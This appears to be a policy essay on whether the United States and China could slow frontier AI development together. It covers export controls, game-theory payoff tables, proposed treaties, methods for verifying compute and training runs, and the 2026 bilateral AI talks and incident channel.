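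A lead of about seven months can give the United States one extra year, but only if China slows down too. This is the best argument for Amodei's demand that the United States tighten controls while it slows its own companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, protection against theft and measures against distillation. If the United States moved at half pace, its lead would last 14 months with China at full pace and 28 months with China at three-quarters pace. China rents a third of its most useful compute abroad. If it lost that third, the American compute advantage would rise from 16-fold to 24-fold. That would add about two months to the American lead, more than half of what the United States would lose by halving its training compute.

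In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to thezvi, he also backs the three export-control bills Congress was considering in December, and argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic describes the task as mostly not squandering the advantage democracies already have.

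The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead. It cites a game-theory model in which a country that is behind stops sprinting only when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. But having fewer chips will slow that country down even if it keeps sprinting. The tension is more serious in diplomacy, because Beijing has less reason to trust a rival that is trying to hold it back.

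Qian objects that Americans may never consider the lead large enough, because the worry about China has become partly psychological. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

Sacks's statements give her some support. While he was Trump's AI czar, he put the American lead at three to six months, according to Wccftech, and said that regulation would help China. By June 2026 his estimate had risen to six to nine months, and he still thought every month counted.

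Wanting a larger lead is reasonable in itself, because each extra month allows more caution and nobody knows the exact size of the gap. But supporters of "get ahead first" could say in advance how large a lead is enough. The required lead is the number of months a slowdown would lose, plus a margin for error. To spend a year at half pace with a three-month margin, the United States would need a lead of six months if China slowed to three-quarters pace, and nine months if China did not slow. ChinaTalk's estimate of the current lead, including unreleased models, is eight to nine months.

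Qian could still turn out to be right for political reasons. Wiblin thinks majorities in both parties probably support stronger export controls, while a law that slows American companies would face a presidential veto. Congress may therefore widen the lead without using any of it to make AI safer.

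## Could the two countries slow down together?

The United States and China could slow down together if both feared uncontrolled AI enough and each could check that the other had slowed. By early December 2026 they had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither commitment would slow AI development in either country.

### When racing pays

Suppose each country would gain 5 points by being ahead in AI and lose 8 by being behind. If both race, neither gets ahead. Racing also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone, so both countries lose 3 points for each country that races. The table gives the American result first, then the Chinese.

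| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 0, 0 | −11, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −11 | −6, −6 |

The United States does better by racing, whatever China does. Its payoff is 2 instead of 0 if China slows, and −6 instead of −11 if China races. China faces the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both race and get −6, although both would get 0 if they both slowed down.

Now suppose AI is twice as dangerous, so that each country that races costs both of them 6 points.

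| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 0, 0 | −14, −1 |
| **US races** | −1, −14 | −12, −12 |

Each country now prefers to slow if the other does, because the added danger of racing alone outweighs the value of a lead, but it would still rather race than be left behind. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. With these numbers, the United States should slow if it is more than two-thirds sure that China will too. If racing lowered each country's score by more than 8 points, each should slow whatever the other did.

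The first table applies to people who think the danger is small or the benefit of leading is large. Trump, who has called fear of AI a "hoax", belongs in this group. The second applies to people who take the danger seriously and want a lead mainly to avoid being dominated. Cooperation is hard even for this group if they accept Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China led. If being behind meant losing 100 points instead of 8, the United States would have to be 99% sure that China would slow down too.

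Xi's public statements are closer to the second table. At the White House in September, he described the competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up, not one with winners and losers, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. He gives up nothing by saying this, and he may value a lead more than he admits. The two countries' situations can also differ. If Washington would race whatever Beijing did, Beijing would race too, even if it preferred that both slow down.

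In a stag hunt, an agreement mainly has to reassure each side that the other will slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also has to punish cheating, for example through a threat to resume racing. If the points in the first table were annual, a country could gain a total of 6 points by cheating for three years, then lose them all in one year of open racing. The threat would be weaker if the cheater had built a decisive lead before racing resumed.

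### What campaigners and AI company staff propose

The July letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks for the means to slow AI development without requiring anyone to slow down immediately. mtslive's *America First*, an essay on the letter, opposes an immediate global slowdown but says there is a strong case for building the tools for one before anyone needs them, so that governments have time to avoid rushed rules that leave a few companies in control of the market.

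According to the same essay, a treaty might not be necessary. If Chinese models improve mostly by copying American ones, slowing American companies might slow both countries. IFP estimates that copying cuts the American lead to about half of what it would otherwise be, which suggests that slowing American companies would only partly slow China.

PauseAI wants a treaty that includes China. The supporter in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue suggests preparing one in stages. The two governments would build ways to monitor each other and agree on a "red line" that would trigger a pause and "green lines" that developers must meet before it ends. They could start on the framework now and use it later if an accident made both more willing to pause. Krueger says he focuses on persuading Americans because China has shown more interest in slowing down.

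The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 required. Countries would also have to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit, so it would be hard to break the ban using a cluster small enough to avoid monitoring.

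### What inspectors would have to check

A treaty that limits AI development needs ways to find large chip clusters, determine what they are used for, and detect research that requires few chips.

| What to check | Proposed methods | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Large chip clusters | Sales records, satellite images, power use, chips that confirm their location, inspections | Export records and outside researchers' tracking of some data centres |
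| Training runs | Monitoring devices, and logs that inspectors partly recompute | Mostly developers' own statements |
| AI-run research | Access to company records, interviews, protection for whistleblowers | Voluntary disclosures, such as Anthropic's index |

The largest clusters are hard to hide because of the electricity they use. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts. A cluster of 10,000 would draw 14 megawatts, which its owner could more easily pass off as ordinary industrial use. Smuggling makes clusters harder to find, and a treaty might need an amnesty to persuade the owners of smuggled chips to declare them.

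Once inspectors find a cluster, they have to learn what it is doing, because the same chips can train models and serve customers. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this. While training a model, the developer would keep a log and regularly save a digital fingerprint of the weights. Inspectors would later pick random stretches of the training, repeat the calculations on chips they trust, and check whether the results match, allowing for small rounding differences.

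Inspectors would not have to repeat much of the work. If a developer used 5% of a cluster's time for undeclared training, checking 60 random stretches would catch it with a probability of

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

This works only for clusters that inspectors know about, and only if the developer cannot forge the logs.

A simpler check would measure how much data moves between chips, since chips exchange data constantly during pretraining and much less when serving customers. But reinforcement learning spends most of its compute on generating attempts, which looks much like serving customers. The ten-year plan to make only inference chips has a similar weakness, because those chips could generate the attempts while a smaller number of older training chips updated the model.

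AI-run research may be the hardest to monitor. Experiments on small models can produce a better training method, and inspectors cannot tell from a lab's electricity use whether it has found a dangerous one. They would depend much more on staff willing to report violations, and reporting is riskier in China than in the United States.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches to verify an AI agreement. These use security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and people, including whistleblowers. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them, so a strict treaty signed now would have to rely heavily on inspections and intelligence services.

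China may also distrust monitoring features in American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied building. Separate devices that both countries had designed and examined might be easier to accept. These devices would also have to keep business and military secrets from the inspectors.

### Cheating, and chip factories built during a pause

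History justifies some of the fear of cheating. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did include inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union each had inspectors watching the gates of a missile plant in the other country.

Inspectors enforcing an AI treaty would not need to catch every violation immediately. A secret project with a fixed stock of chips could improve its models only through better methods. Under the assumptions used earlier, it would progress at most about 40% as fast as before. At that pace, China would need about 17 months to make up a seven-month American lead, so inspectors would have more than a year to find the project. They would have less time if China stole the weights of American models, or if AI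 could by then find better methods quickly.

China would have no lead to protect it if an American company cheated, and would fall further behind. It may therefore want stricter inspections than the United States does, although it is usually the more secretive of the two.

A country could also obey the limits on training while building chip factories, then leave the treaty with far more compute than it had at the start. At first this would favour the United States, which would add at least 43 times as much compute in a year as Huawei, based on production estimates for 2026. If the pause lasted into the 2030s and China solved its manufacturing problems, the advantage could shift to China.

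The treaty would therefore have to cover chips as well as training. It could cap production, or require every new chip to go into a data centre that inspectors can visit. Advanced chip factories are easier to watch than software, because they are large, cost billions of dollars and depend on machines from a few suppliers. Inspectors could count shipments at the factory gates, much as they did with missiles. The count would be less reliable if China learned to build the whole supply chain at home, and a long pause would give it time to try.

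### What the two governments have agreed

The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts (Singer, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, 2026). People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Even so, the two countries agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

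Anthropic's Mythos Preview revived the talks in 2026. American officials became interested in an emergency channel after seeing how well the model could hack, and some in Beijing shared their alarm. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first dialogue took place in September as part of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

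At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments published almost identical descriptions of the agreement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The main difference is that the White House says the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text calls the technology AI throughout.

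The channel's usefulness depends on details that neither government has published. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on when to warn each other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be one trigger. Kyle Chan expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. As of 17 November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

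Bessent described wider ambitions that month, saying he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared testing methods would help lay the groundwork for a treaty, since both sides would need to agree on which models are dangerous.

The accounts of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November differ much more:

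- Trump told NBC that both sides thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He called this one of the trip's main achievements in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
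- Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither agreement. In its account, Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

Xi's phrase about human control is compatible with Bessent's claim but much vaguer, and in that account China had not confirmed a military commitment. The commitment would also be hard to verify, because a drone looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target. Even if both sides kept the commitment, they could go on training more capable models as fast as before.

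At the Shenzhen summit, Trump also rejected global rules that could "control or stifle" AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) paraphrases him, although he said AI's harmful elements needed careful management. His position may still allow a deal between the two countries, since that need not be a global rule, but it is hard to reconcile with the worldwide treaty PauseAI wants.

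Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI talks with China under President Biden, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic goal for now is to discuss how each country sees the risks.

Talks can also stop for reasons unrelated to AI. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to reopen it, but they have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. An AI treaty would need to survive such disputes, because a pause that collapsed during one could lead to a sudden race. Trump and Xi have another chance to make progress at the G20 summit in Miami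 in mid-December.

### Are export controls something to trade?

Washington could offer to relax its chip controls in return for Chinese limits on AI development. China seems to want relief. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China objected strongly to the controls at the Geneva talks.

The United States and China have already bargained over export controls. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in return China suspended new restrictions on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. This deal does not show that China would also accept limits on AI, a much larger concession, in return for looser US controls.

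The controls also make American proposals look less sincere. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Their suspicion is easier to sustain when the country proposing the limits is also restricting their access to chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that after the November chip rule, China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and a Chinese trade expert warned that relations could deteriorate further.

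But the damage was limited. Xi met Trump three days after the rule came out, welcomed him at the airport and called for more coordination on AI safety. The controls did more visible harm in Geneva, where they dominated the discussion. China might have raised them to avoid a subject it did not take seriously, so removing them might not have saved the talks.

What Washington offers matters too. The H200 would be a weak offer, because Beijing told companies to avoid it, and Bessent says Chinese orders have been few. Chipmaking machines would be a much stronger offer, since Chinese chipmakers still want them. But they would also help China build up its chip industry during a pause, and Washington could not take them back if China cheated.

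Access to rented chips could be the best thing for the United States to offer in a deal. It could let Chinese companies rent more chips in overseas data centres that inspectors from both countries can visit. The chips would help Chinese companies serve customers, both governments would gain practice at monitoring, and operators could cut off access after a violation. Beijing might refuse because the deal would prolong the dependence on Washington that it is trying to end.

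Washington has shown no sign of planning such an offer. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the restrictions on chips and remote access would stay, and he treats the military agreement as separate from the competition. The bills before Congress could make a trade harder by giving lawmakers more say over chip exports. If Congress wants controls to be useful in negotiations, it could let the president relax them in return for limits that inspectors can verify.
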